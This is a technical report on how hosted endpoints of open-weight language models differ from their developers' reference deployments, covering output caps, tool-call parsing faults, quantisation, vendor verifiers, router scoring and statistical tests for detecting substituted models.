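The worst scores came from limits on output length. One GLM-5.3 endpoint capped responses at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on HLE-250, against 63.6% for the reference. Another capped them at 32,000 tokens and scored 24.8%.

Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints had caps of about 32,000 tokens, and about half of their responses reached the cap without an answer. If those responses would otherwise have been right as often as the rest, losing them would have cut the score from 55.4% to about 28%. The endpoints scored 22.3% and 28.5%, so the cap explains most of the loss, and worse weights or lower precision can explain little of it.

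This is the easiest of the faults to avoid. If a request specifies a maximum output length, OpenRouter sends it only to providers that support responses of that length, so a request for 64,000 tokens will not go to a host that stops at 16,384.

A third GLM-5.3 endpoint also reached its output limit, but for a different reason. Most of its HLE-250 responses got stuck repeating the same reasoning until they hit the limit, and it scored 19.6%. With a higher limit, those responses would probably have kept repeating for longer.

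Other endpoints generated fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same setting. Two hosts of GLM-5.3 Flash generated about 30% fewer, with no responses cut off, and scored 48.4% and 48.6%, compared with 55.4% for the reference. The hosts might have ignored the reasoning setting, as Azure did in 2025, or changed the prompt. Token counts don't identify the cause, but a tester can check them without knowing any of the right answers. At the launch in August, Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring endpoints generated roughly half as many tokens as the reference.

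Faults in tool calling are more varied. Suppose the travel app's weather tool takes a location as an object with separate fields for city and country. Some endpoints returned such objects as text containing the same characters, so a program looking for the "city" field would not find it, and the call would fail. Two hosts of GLM-5.3 Flash and one of GLM-5.3 had this fault. A second host of GLM-5.3 corrupted parameter names, and a third forced the arguments into a fixed order and lost some of them. These three GLM-5.3 endpoints scored between 50.7% and 51.9% on BFCL-500, compared with 57.3% for the reference.

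Two of the five endpoints for Muse Spark Open had the opposite problem and turned text into numbers, which ruins a booking ID such as 00417. They scored 49.9% and 50.7% on BFCL-500, against the reference's 59.1%, but were within two points of it on the other tests. They may have been running SGLang without a parser fix like the one the reference needed. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints did even worse in August, scoring 22% against 37%.

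Some hosts also end a request after a fixed time or close the connection before the model has finished. This removes the longest answers, much as an output cap does.

In one case the company found no cause. The endpoint scored below the reference on reasoning and long context, although it showed no truncation and used a normal number of reasoning tokens. Different weights or a subtle bug could explain the lower scores. Benchmark scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, and statistical tests that compare the distribution of an endpoint's outputs with the reference's are better suited to the task.

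### Endpoints with 4-bit weights

Artificial Analysis found little evidence that quantisation explains why some endpoints perform badly. The reference for GLM-5.3 Flash uses the official 8-bit weights, and all three endpoints with 4-bit (FP4) weights were statistically in line with it, scoring from 97.2 to 104.2. The one FP4 endpoint for Muse Spark Open scored at least 99.5 against a 16-bit reference.

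Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, writes that OpenRouter has seen no measurable effect of quantisation alone on the quality of tool calls. Oliva usually blames tool-call parsers, and says the fault tends to lie in the inference engine rather than with a provider lowering quality to save money. The independent results agree with OpenRouter here, which matters because it earns its money by selling access to these providers and so has a reason to judge them favourably.

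One dissenter is Umans, a company that hosts GLM-5.2. When it was short of capacity, it tried an FP4 copy that would have cut the weights from about 744 gigabytes to 420. It judged the copy "fast, cheap, and not worth serving" in the full title of its post, *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*. The rejection is more credible because Umans stood to gain from the smaller copy.

*Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* raises a different objection. It argues that buyers should also compare token counts, because an endpoint that needs more tokens to reach the same answer can cost more despite its lower price per token. An accuracy index would not measure those extra tokens. In NVIDIA's own tests of an FP4 version of GLM-5.2, scores improved on three of the five benchmarks and the largest drop was 0.81 points. Higher token use would fit the laboratory finding that quantised models sometimes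 abandon a correct answer and keep reasoning.

### Moonshot's test of tool calls

Moonshot AI began checking other companies' endpoints in 2025, after users complained that Kimi K2 called tools unreliably on some of them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the set of 4,000 requests that exposed the template and parser faults in vLLM, compares each endpoint's responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

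It has two measures. The simpler one is the share of an endpoint's tool calls that are valid. The other is agreement on when to call a tool at all. Moonshot calculates it as an F1 score, which combines two proportions:

precision = calls in common / calls by the endpoint

recall = calls in common / calls by the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 100 requests, the endpoint calls one on 90, and 80 requests are in both groups. Precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80. The F1 score is 0.84.

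A score of 0.84 happens to be about the highest that can be expected. When Moonshot ran its own service several times, the responses matched earlier ones with an average F1 of 0.84 for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 and 0.76 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The match is imperfect because the models generate tokens partly at random. Moonshot accepts scores above 0.80 for the first model and 0.73 for the second.

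In the results of 15 November 2025 for the September version, the two measures often disagreed.

| Where the model ran | F1 | Tool calls | In a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 1,365 | 100% |
| SGLang | 80% or more | 1,269 | 73% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |

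Groq's calls were all valid, but its endpoint often called a tool when Moonshot's did not, or the other way round. Together's endpoint called tools at the right moments but got the format wrong more than a quarter of the time. Baseten, AtlasCloud and Volcengine had similar results, with between 72% and 73% of calls valid, very close to the open-source engine SGLang. Together and these three companies were probably running a standard engine without a component like Moonshot's Enforcer.

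An F1 of 50% is only two points above what an endpoint would score by calling a tool on every one of the 4,000 requests. The documentation of *Vendor Verifier*, a program that makes the same comparison, includes an example with GPT-4o, a model from another company. GPT-4o scores 61% against Kimi K2 on 2,000 requests, so by this measure it resembled Kimi K2 more than Nebius's copy did.

Kimi K2 Thinking uses tools more often, so an endpoint that always called a tool would get a higher F1 score, 66%. Chutes scored 68%. Its endpoint made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot's, and its F1 implies that it matched nearly all of Moonshot's calls and made about 1,700 extra ones.

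Neither measure checks whether a call was sensible. For example, an endpoint passes both if it looks up the weather in Porto when the user asked about Lisbon.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot released a broader test together with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks:

1. a preliminary check that the endpoint enforces the model's fixed decoding settings
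2. OCRBench, a five-minute test of whether the model can read text in images
3. MMMU Pro, which uses varied images to find errors in how the host prepares them
4. AIME 2025, whose long answers expose cache bugs and damage from quantisation that short tests miss
5. the tool-call test from the earlier verifier
6. SWE-bench, which Moonshot has not published because it needs a special environment to run code.

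Moonshot added the preliminary check because many of the poor scores users reported came from the wrong decoding settings. In thinking mode, its service now accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the documentation for an independent version, explains how to test whether another host does the same. The program sends the message "Say 'OK' and nothing else" with one setting changed. The endpoint should return an error if the value is wrong and a normal response if it is the default. Nobody can therefore run a benchmark at temperature 0 on a compliant endpoint in thinking mode.

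AIME 2025 works well for comparing hosts of the same model, though it is nearly useless for ranking strong models. Moonshot's service averages 98.4% over 32 runs with a cap of 98,304 tokens, so a host that gets 90% almost certainly has a problem. Contamination also matters less, because every host has the same weights. It could still hide some damage if the model has memorized an answer it could no longer reach by reasoning.

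A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or about 240 GPU-hours. A provider can afford this but most customers can't, though they can run the preliminary check for almost nothing.

Moonshot AI sells access to Kimi models, so it competes with the providers it grades. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the results as a way to help customers choose a provider, then promotes Moonshot's own service as better at tool calls. The scoring also favours Moonshot because its responses are the standard. A rival can at best match them, even if it makes better decisions about when to use a tool.

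Still, the results do not look rigged. DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence and Novita all met the F1 threshold for the September model with 100% valid calls. Moonshot has published the code and half of the requests (2,000), and anyone can repeat the comparison on them with EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

Publishing the requests also weakens the test, because providers can tune their services to them. A dishonest provider could recognise a test request and send it to a better copy of the model. Keeping the other half private helps only a little, since providers still receive those requests during tests. GPQA Diamond, AIME and other public benchmarks have the same weakness. Some tuning is welcome, such as repairing a parser, which helps everyone. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do.

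### OpenRouter's provider scores

OpenRouter uses provider tests to decide where requests go. Since March 2026, it has by default put weak providers last for any request that includes tools. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* guide lists three signals: speed, the rate of faulty tool calls in real traffic, and scores on two benchmarks that OpenRouter runs itself.

OpenRouter counts a request as faulty if any of its tool calls is not valid JSON (a standard data format), has no tool name, names a tool the customer did not offer, or has arguments that break the declared format. If the customer's limit cuts a call short, OpenRouter does not count this against the provider.

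The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, with ten passes per run at temperature 0.5, and the airline part of Tau2-Bench, a successor to TAU-bench, with one pass at temperature 0. Each run uses one fixed endpoint. The public score covers the last 32 days, so some results from before a provider fixes a fault will still count for about a month afterward. The scores are not comparable with those from Groq's openbench, because openbench shuffles the options so that the correct answer is always B, and OpenRouter changed this.

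OpenRouter has no reference deployment. For each model and benchmark, it takes the median of the endpoints' scores over roughly the first three weeks of testing, and demotes an endpoint whose score falls more than two standard deviations below that median. This catches a provider that is much worse than the rest but will miss a fault that most of them share. The timing is also odd, because Oliva says that providers differ most just after a model's launch. If testing begins then, later scores will be judged against a low median and a large standard deviation.

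Oliva reports that with the new routing, the error rate for tool calls fell by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, from around 8% of requests to nearly 1%. DeepSeek V3.2's score on the airline test rose from 69% to 74%. The before-and-after figures cover about two days of live traffic, and customers may have sent different requests before and after the change. That is unlikely to explain a drop from 8% to 1%, but it could partly explain smaller ones, such as the 16% fall in DeepSeek V3.2's error rate.

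*So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduced the public scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 7 September. Moustafa runs Olly, an AI assistant that has handled more than 18 million messages, about a third of them on open models through OpenRouter. Of the 32 providers with scores on both benchmarks, 28 scored between 84% and 90% on GPQA Diamond, and the other four scored between 70% and 76%. DeepSeek's own endpoint ranked first on both benchmarks, with 90.2% on GPQA Diamond and 81.3% on the other. DigitalOcean scored 75.3% and 58.4%.

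Small differences in score on this board mean little. With 45 airline tasks, the fewest that OpenRouter accepts for a run, a score of 75% has a standard error of 6.5 points. Pooling a month of runs reduces the error, but chance could still easily explain the order of the providers in the middle, though not DigitalOcean's 23-point deficit.

The two tests also detect different faults. Sail Research was near the bottom on GPQA Diamond, with 70.8%, but slightly above average on the airline tasks, with 75.2%. A host that cuts long reasoning short would likely show this pattern, though Moustafa does not establish the cause. A provider's score with one model also does not carry over to another. DigitalOcean scored 89.6% on GPQA Diamond with GLM-5.3 Flash, higher than the developer's own endpoint. AtlasCloud, which scored below 40% with GLM-4.6 in Epoch's test, scored 88.3% with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

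After filtering out 4-bit hosts for a month, Moustafa compared the scores with each provider's declared precision and concluded that the filter was pointless, because the 4-bit hosts scored in the middle of the 8-bit ones. Their medians were slightly lower, at 87.9% against 89.0% on GPQA Diamond and 74.1% against 75.4% on the airline tasks. With five 4-bit hosts, a gap of one point may well be noise, and it is tiny compared with the gap between the good and bad hosts within each group. The precision labels may also mean little, since the official weights of the later V4.1 Flash, and perhaps those of V4 Flash, mix 4-bit and 8-bit numbers.

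In one of several small tests of individual providers, Moustafa sent the same prompt to 23 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, three times each at low, high and maximum reasoning effort, and counted the reasoning tokens. Most hosts respected the setting, but DigitalOcean, GMICloud, Mancer and Venice appeared not to. Three calls per setting are too few to confirm this. GMICloud still scored 89.0% on GPQA Diamond, so ignoring the setting does not always lower a score. The effect depends on how much effort the host uses instead.

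Another test used three tiny images: a letter, a plain colour and a word on a coloured background. Qwen3.5 122B mistook a K for an R and red for blue on DeepInfra's endpoint, but got everything right on four other hosts. Venice and Together accepted images for another model, MiniMax M3, and reported success, but the model replied that it had received no image. MiniMax M3 also got the colours wrong on every host that did pass the images on, including its developer's own. Moustafa attributed MiniMax M3's colour errors to the model and the other failures to the providers.

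## Statistical tests of whether an endpoint serves the claimed model

A provider can swap a model's weights for a cheaper version without lowering its benchmark scores enough for anyone to notice. Statistical tests look for such swaps by checking whether an endpoint's answers differ from those of a reference deployment by more than chance would explain. The tests need no answer key, so they work with any prompt, but a difference does not show whether the endpoint's answers are worse.

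### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a formal test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the official weights give answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the endpoint does. The tester wants to know whether P = Q, but can see only samples from each. (If P is the same endpoint at an earlier date, the test detects change over time.)

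Counting identical answers would rarely help. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can write 128,000⁵⁰ different answers of 50 tokens, and two samples from the same model may have no answer in common. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They use this count as a measure of similarity and calculate

distance = (mean similarity among reference answers) + (mean similarity among endpoint answers) − 2 × (mean similarity between the two groups)

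This estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. If P and Q are the same, an endpoint answer resembles the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble one another, so the estimate is close to zero.

Suppose that for one prompt the official weights answer ABC and ABD, where each letter is a token, and the endpoint answers AEC and AEF. The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. Between the groups, ABC and AEC match in two positions, while the other three pairs match only in the first. The mean similarity between the groups is (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.25, and the distance is

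2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5

Scaling the similarities so that each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself would turn this into 0.5.

Whether 1.5 is large depends on how much the answers vary by chance. A permutation test checks this by pooling the four answers and splitting them into two pairs again, which can be done in three ways.

| First pair | Second pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, ABD | AEC, AEF | 1.5 |
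| ABC, AEC | ABD, AEF | 0 |
| ABC, AEF | ABD, AEC | −1.5 |

If the endpoint ran the official weights, the three splits would be equally likely. The real split has the largest distance, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are too few to show a difference. In practice, a tester collects hundreds of answers, shuffles them many times, and flags the endpoint if no more than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as that of the real split.

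The distance can miss differences between models because it treats each position separately. If one model answers AB or CD with equal probability and another answers AD or CB with equal probability, both have the same letter frequencies at each position, so the expected distance is zero.

### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, by lowering the precision or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). They used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected the alteration about three times in four, but power varied widely between models.

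| Model | Detects 4-bit copy | Detects 8-bit copy | Flags unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma 2 9B, the test flagged the 8-bit copy no more often than the original.

In summer 2024 the team applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies, serving four Llama models. The team first had to reproduce each provider's chat template. The default template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, but the team left it out because the prompt token counts reported by the providers implied that their templates did too. The team flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit copy.

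The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's and two of Groq's. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one would be expected to be flagged by chance, so most of these differences must be real. But they may not come from different weights. Three of Perplexity's continuations of one prompt credited a book to St. Martin's Press in 1988, while those from the official weights varied in these details. A lower temperature would also reduce variation, and the test is very sensitive to temperature.

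Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The samples and code are public, so anyone can repeat the calculations. A pass doesn't always rule out quantisation, which Together had disclosed using, because the test has almost no power to detect 8-bit copies of some models.

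### Missed substitutions and false alarms

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a dishonest provider could escape detection. For smaller models, Gao and colleagues' test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone. The test worked better on models with 70 billion weights, but its detection rate fell to about 5% when an 8-bit copy answered one request in five and the official weights answered the rest.

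Other text-based methods did no better. Classifiers trained to distinguish the original model's answers from a quantised copy's were right about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Asking a model who made it reveals at most its family, and usually not even that if the system prompt gives it another name.

Cai and colleagues also warn that legitimate software differences can produce false results. Their evidence is weak. They cite large distances Gao and colleagues measured between copies of one model, even at a reputable provider such as Together, but Together's endpoints passed the test.

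A later audit found a much clearer example in Hugging Face's service, which left out the space at the start of Mistral 7B's answers. The test compared answers character by character, so the missing space shifted every later character, and the test flagged the endpoint every time. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

### A test based on ranks

That audit comes from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The test measures how typical each answer would be if it had come from the official weights, rather than matching answers position by position.

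The tester sends a prompt to the endpoint once and generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the official weights. To score an answer, the tester uses the official model to order all possible next tokens from most to least likely at each position, and notes the place of the token that appears in the answer. The score is the average natural logarithm of these places. An answer whose three tokens were in first, first and fourth place scores (ln 1 + ln 1 + ln 4) / 3 = 0.46. If 30 of the 100 reference answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, its rank r is 0.30.

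If the endpoint runs the official weights, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The tester repeats the procedure for n prompts, usually 100, sorts the ranks from smallest to largest, and measures how far they are from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.38, because the endpoint's answers are consistently less typical than the official model's.

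The rank test is harder for a provider to recognise than Gao and colleagues' test because it sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary questions from real users. Gao and colleagues' test sends the same prompt about ten times, so a dishonest provider could notice the repetition and route those prompts to the genuine model. However, Zhu and colleagues did not try the rank test against a provider that knows the method.

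It was also better at detecting 4-bit copies with the same number of requests. Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. On ordinary chat prompts, the newer and older tests averaged 0.39 and 0.21 for Gemma 2 9B, and 0.59 and 0.50 for Mistral 7B. They were nearly equal for Llama 3.2 3B. Both tests were close to useless on 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral.

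The test uses fewer requests but requires more local computing. For a hundred prompts, the tester needs 10,000 answers from the official weights and has to run the model to score them. This is easy for the models in the study, but Kimi K2 would require 16 GPUs, the same requirement that led customers to use a hosted service.

### Honest services that look dishonest

Both tests compare the endpoint with one reference deployment, but honest providers run the same weights in many ways. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences for coding agents by running Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that a provider might reasonably use, with different system prompts, decoding settings and official 8-bit versions. When they switched off the model's reasoning mode, Gao and colleagues' test and the rank test both flagged the service in every audit, although the weights were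 correct.

More data makes false accusations more common. When Lu and colleagues used their own measures to compare services with a single reference, quadrupling the data raised the average rate of false accusations from 24% to 37%. The tests worked as intended, because the output really had changed and more data made the change easier to detect.

Whether the accusation is false depends on what the provider promised. A customer who paid for high reasoning effort has a legitimate complaint if the service uses less, as Azure's did with gpt-oss-120b. A tester therefore has to list the acceptable configurations before judging whether an endpoint serves what the provider promised. Lu and colleagues include this list in the claim they test, and flag a service only if no configuration on the list explains its behaviour.

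Applying the same rule to the older tests removed most of their false positives, but the tests still missed some model changes. Gao and colleagues' test, recalibrated this way, did worse than chance at detecting a copy of Qwen3.5-27B modified to remove its refusals. Lu and colleagues got much better results by combining several kinds of evidence and requiring one configuration to explain all of them. Their method is only a month old, and so far only its developers have reported results.

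Other researchers have tried to avoid this problem by giving the model a few fixed options. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which of several equivalent tools a model picks, because changing the system prompt does not necessarily affect that choice. Even after recalibration, this measure produced too many false positives for three of the proprietary models Lu and colleagues tested. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used simple questions with a fixed set of answers and found that changed settings could still make a test reject the correct model.

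### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test to detect a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The test is based on the idea that legitimate settings tend to shift all of an endpoint's answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write.

The test first scores each answer by how surprising it is. The surprise of a token with probability p is −ln p. For each position, the official model also gives the average surprise to expect and its variance. The score is

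z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(total variance)

Suppose three candidate tokens at a position have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their surprises are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, the expected surprise is 0.90 and the variance is 0.32. An answer with ten such positions that used the most likely token four times and the least likely one six times would have a z of about 3.9. An answer from the official model would rarely score that high.

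Next, the tester chooses one temperature for the whole batch. A provider that runs the model at a higher temperature than expected makes all the answers look more surprising. The test recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which they add up to nearly zero. This step also absorbs much of the effect of the many other settings that shift the whole batch, such as top-p.

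The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the tester runs the official weights in 16 to 19 honest configurations, with various temperatures, penalties for repeated words, system prompts and levels of precision. For each configuration, the tester finds the count that only 5% of simulated honest audits exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it was 7 out of 200, so an endpoint was flagged if at least 8 answers scored above 3.

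Mei and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate on 26 real endpoints, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma 4 31B. The highest rate was 6.9%, below the 10% limit they had set. They relied on the providers' documents and a short test of the temperature setting to classify the endpoints as honest, so they could not be certain which weights each one ran.

To measure power, they mixed answers from other models with answers from the official weights. The table gives the chance of detection when 10% of 200 answers came from another model.

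| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 100% |

The test rarely detected Qwen3.6-27B as a substitute when its long answers came from the developer's platform. Power never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. Power reached 100% when the answers came from an outside provider's copy of the same model. Settings on the developer's platform may have made the answers look more typical of Qwen3.8-27B, so a provider might be able to hide a substitute by adjusting such settings.

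The older tests had zero power on short answers when they used the same honest configurations to set their thresholds. In that comparison, only 10% of answers came from the closest substitute for each model, so the older tests might still detect a complete replacement. The researchers also gave Gao and colleagues' test only two answers per prompt. In a separate check on Qwen3.8-27B, they restored the usual ten and raised the share of substituted answers to 25%, but the test still detected neither of the two substitutes.

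The results depend on which configurations are on the list of honest ones. When Mei and colleagues left out the penalties for repeated words, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed the test 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. The list also included 4-bit weights, and on short answers the test almost never flagged the real endpoints that used them. A customer who objects to 4-bit weights would need a different list, and probably a different test.

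An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. This test takes much less compute than the rank test because the official weights only have to score the endpoint's answers, not generate 100 of their own for every prompt.

### Unofficial resellers

The evidence of outright substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models through their own accounts and do not disclose where they send requests. This definition excludes routers such as OpenRouter. The paper found 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested eight models on each of three popular services.

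The fingerprinting program LLMmap asks an endpoint a few carefully chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In a test of 24 endpoints, the closest match for 11 was a different model from the one advertised. On two services, answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Four of the six DeepSeek endpoints also matched a different model. In two of those four cases, DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like its non-reasoning one, which could also happen if a reseller switched the reasoning off instead of substituting the model.

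Gao and colleagues' test gave similar results, rejecting 40 of 66 comparisons with the official services. Zhang and colleagues then checked both methods on six endpoints they had built. The fingerprints wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, compared with 4.7% and 18.7% for Gao and colleagues' test. These low false-positive rates make it very unlikely that all 11 mismatches were mistakes, though the honest endpoints in the trial probably varied less than real ones do.

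Zhang and colleagues don't treat a match as proof of which model ran, or a mismatch as proof of intent. Their results apply only to the three services and don't suggest that nearly half the endpoints of established providers are fake.

### Whether different answers are worse answers

A difference in the text may be harmless, like the choice between "Queens" and "New York City" in the answers about Feynman. Gao and colleagues looked for a link between such differences and quality by comparing pairs of Llama copies on HumanEval, the coding benchmark. Pairs with a greater distance between their answers tended to have a larger gap in accuracy, and distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gaps (R² = 0.392).

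Some of the exceptions arose because two copies failed in different ways. Perplexity's copy of Llama 3.1 8B wrote code that didn't work, while a 4-bit copy wrote nonsense, so the distance between them was large even though both scored below 10%. A large distance therefore gives a customer a reason to run a benchmark, but it can't replace the benchmark.

The resellers' endpoints show that fingerprinting and benchmarks can each miss a problem that the other detects. The fingerprint of one endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.6%, so that benchmark would hardly have revealed the swap. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, where they scored 3.3% and 14.4%. All three endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint but scored about 37% on a medical exam on which Google's own service scored 84%.

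Wu and colleagues compared text and quality directly, using DeepSeek V4 Flash on DeepSeek's own service and six outside endpoints. They measured the text in two ways. For the first, they used 12 prompts that asked the model to choose a digit at random with stated odds, and sent each prompt 50 times. They compared the endpoint's choices with the official probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

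D = Σ q ln(q / p)

Here p is the official model's probability of each digit and q is the endpoint's. If the official model picks 1 and 2 equally often and the endpoint picks 1 80% of the time, D = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19. A correction removes the divergence that chance would produce in a small sample.

The researchers designed the second measure to catch occasional large deviations that an average would hide. They collected 20 long answers from each endpoint and calculated how far the average surprisal of the tokens was from the value expected under the official model.

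| Endpoint | Average divergence | Largest deviation in a long answer | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.035 | 53.9% |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 0.029 | 50.6% |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.16 | 0.029 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 0.020 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.30 | 0.050 | 58.4% |
| DeepInfra | 0.12 | 0.035 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 0.060 | 37.1% |

All six outside endpoints differed from the official probabilities by more than chance could explain, but the size of the difference had little visible connection with accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, all seven endpoints scored between 69.7% and 74.7%. With so few endpoints and such a narrow range, a link would have been hard to detect. On Terminal-Bench, Aliyun had by far the highest divergence but scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service.

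DigitalOcean had both the largest deviations in long answers and the lowest Terminal-Bench score. Its pass rate fell from 82.6% on the shortest quarter of tasks to 13.6% on the longest quarter. Wu and colleagues suggest that rare but severe deviations may do more harm in long tasks, because a task with more steps gives them more chances to occur.

Longer tasks are also harder, however, and the pass rates of five other endpoints on the same tasks show how much harder. Wu and colleagues measured a task's length by the number of requests these five endpoints typically made to the model.

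| Tasks | DigitalOcean | Five other endpoints | Timeouts at DigitalOcean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 82.6% | 76.5% | 4 of 23 |
| Second quarter | 31.8% | 62.7% | 10 of 22 |
| Third quarter | 18.2% | 37.3% | 16 of 22 |
| Longest quarter | 13.6% | 28.2% | 17 of 22 |

DigitalOcean's pass rate fell by 69 points and the other endpoints' by 48, so difficulty could explain about 70% of DigitalOcean's fall. The remaining 21 points are probably not due to chance, since their 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 36. But they don't fit well with the proposed explanation that harmful deviations accumulate with every step. If they did accumulate, DigitalOcean should fall further behind as tasks get longer, yet it passed about half as many tasks as the others in each of the last three quarters.

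A slow service is a simpler explanation, because 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures were timeouts. StreamLake also doesn't fit the theory well, since it had the second-largest deviation in a long answer but a higher pass rate than DeepSeek. Wu and colleagues call their explanation exploratory. They also ran the benchmark and the text measurements at different times, so the endpoint may have changed in between.

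### Log probabilities

Testers who see only text have to estimate probabilities that the model has already calculated. If a provider returned the log probability of each token, a tester could run the same text through the official weights and compare the numbers. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method and say it can reveal even quantisation.

The numbers never match perfectly, because of the same rounding effects that make answers vary at temperature 0. Cai and colleagues found small differences when they changed the inference engine or the type of Nvidia GPU, even with the same weights. A tester therefore still needs to know how much deployments of the claimed model differ from one another before setting a threshold.

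Kim and Lee found in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* that a test could screen for models derived from a known one if providers returned just one log probability per token. Across 182 variants in six families, the method rated a randomly chosen descendant as more suspicious than a similar but unrelated model 85% to nearly 100% of the time. It could not identify the specific descendant, and a hostile system prompt could defeat it, so they recommend using it to decide which endpoints to investigate further.

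In March 2025, seven of the 11 companies that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned some log probabilities, while Amazon Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic returned none. Companies with proprietary models have a reason to withhold them, because researchers have used detailed probabilities to extract information about hidden weights. Hosts of open-weight models have less to protect, but a dishonest host could return genuine log probabilities only for requests it recognises as tests.

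### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment closes this loophole by running the model in a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter during operation. Nvidia has built this into its GPUs since the Hopper generation. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, with a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and weights. If the fingerprint matches that of the official weights and every response comes from inside the protected area, the provider cannot switch models without customers finding out.

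Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell about 3%, from 971 tokens a second to 943. It fell 15% with a single request, but providers care more about performance on busy machines. These results don't establish the slowdown for a model like Kimi K2, which has to move data constantly between 16 GPUs.

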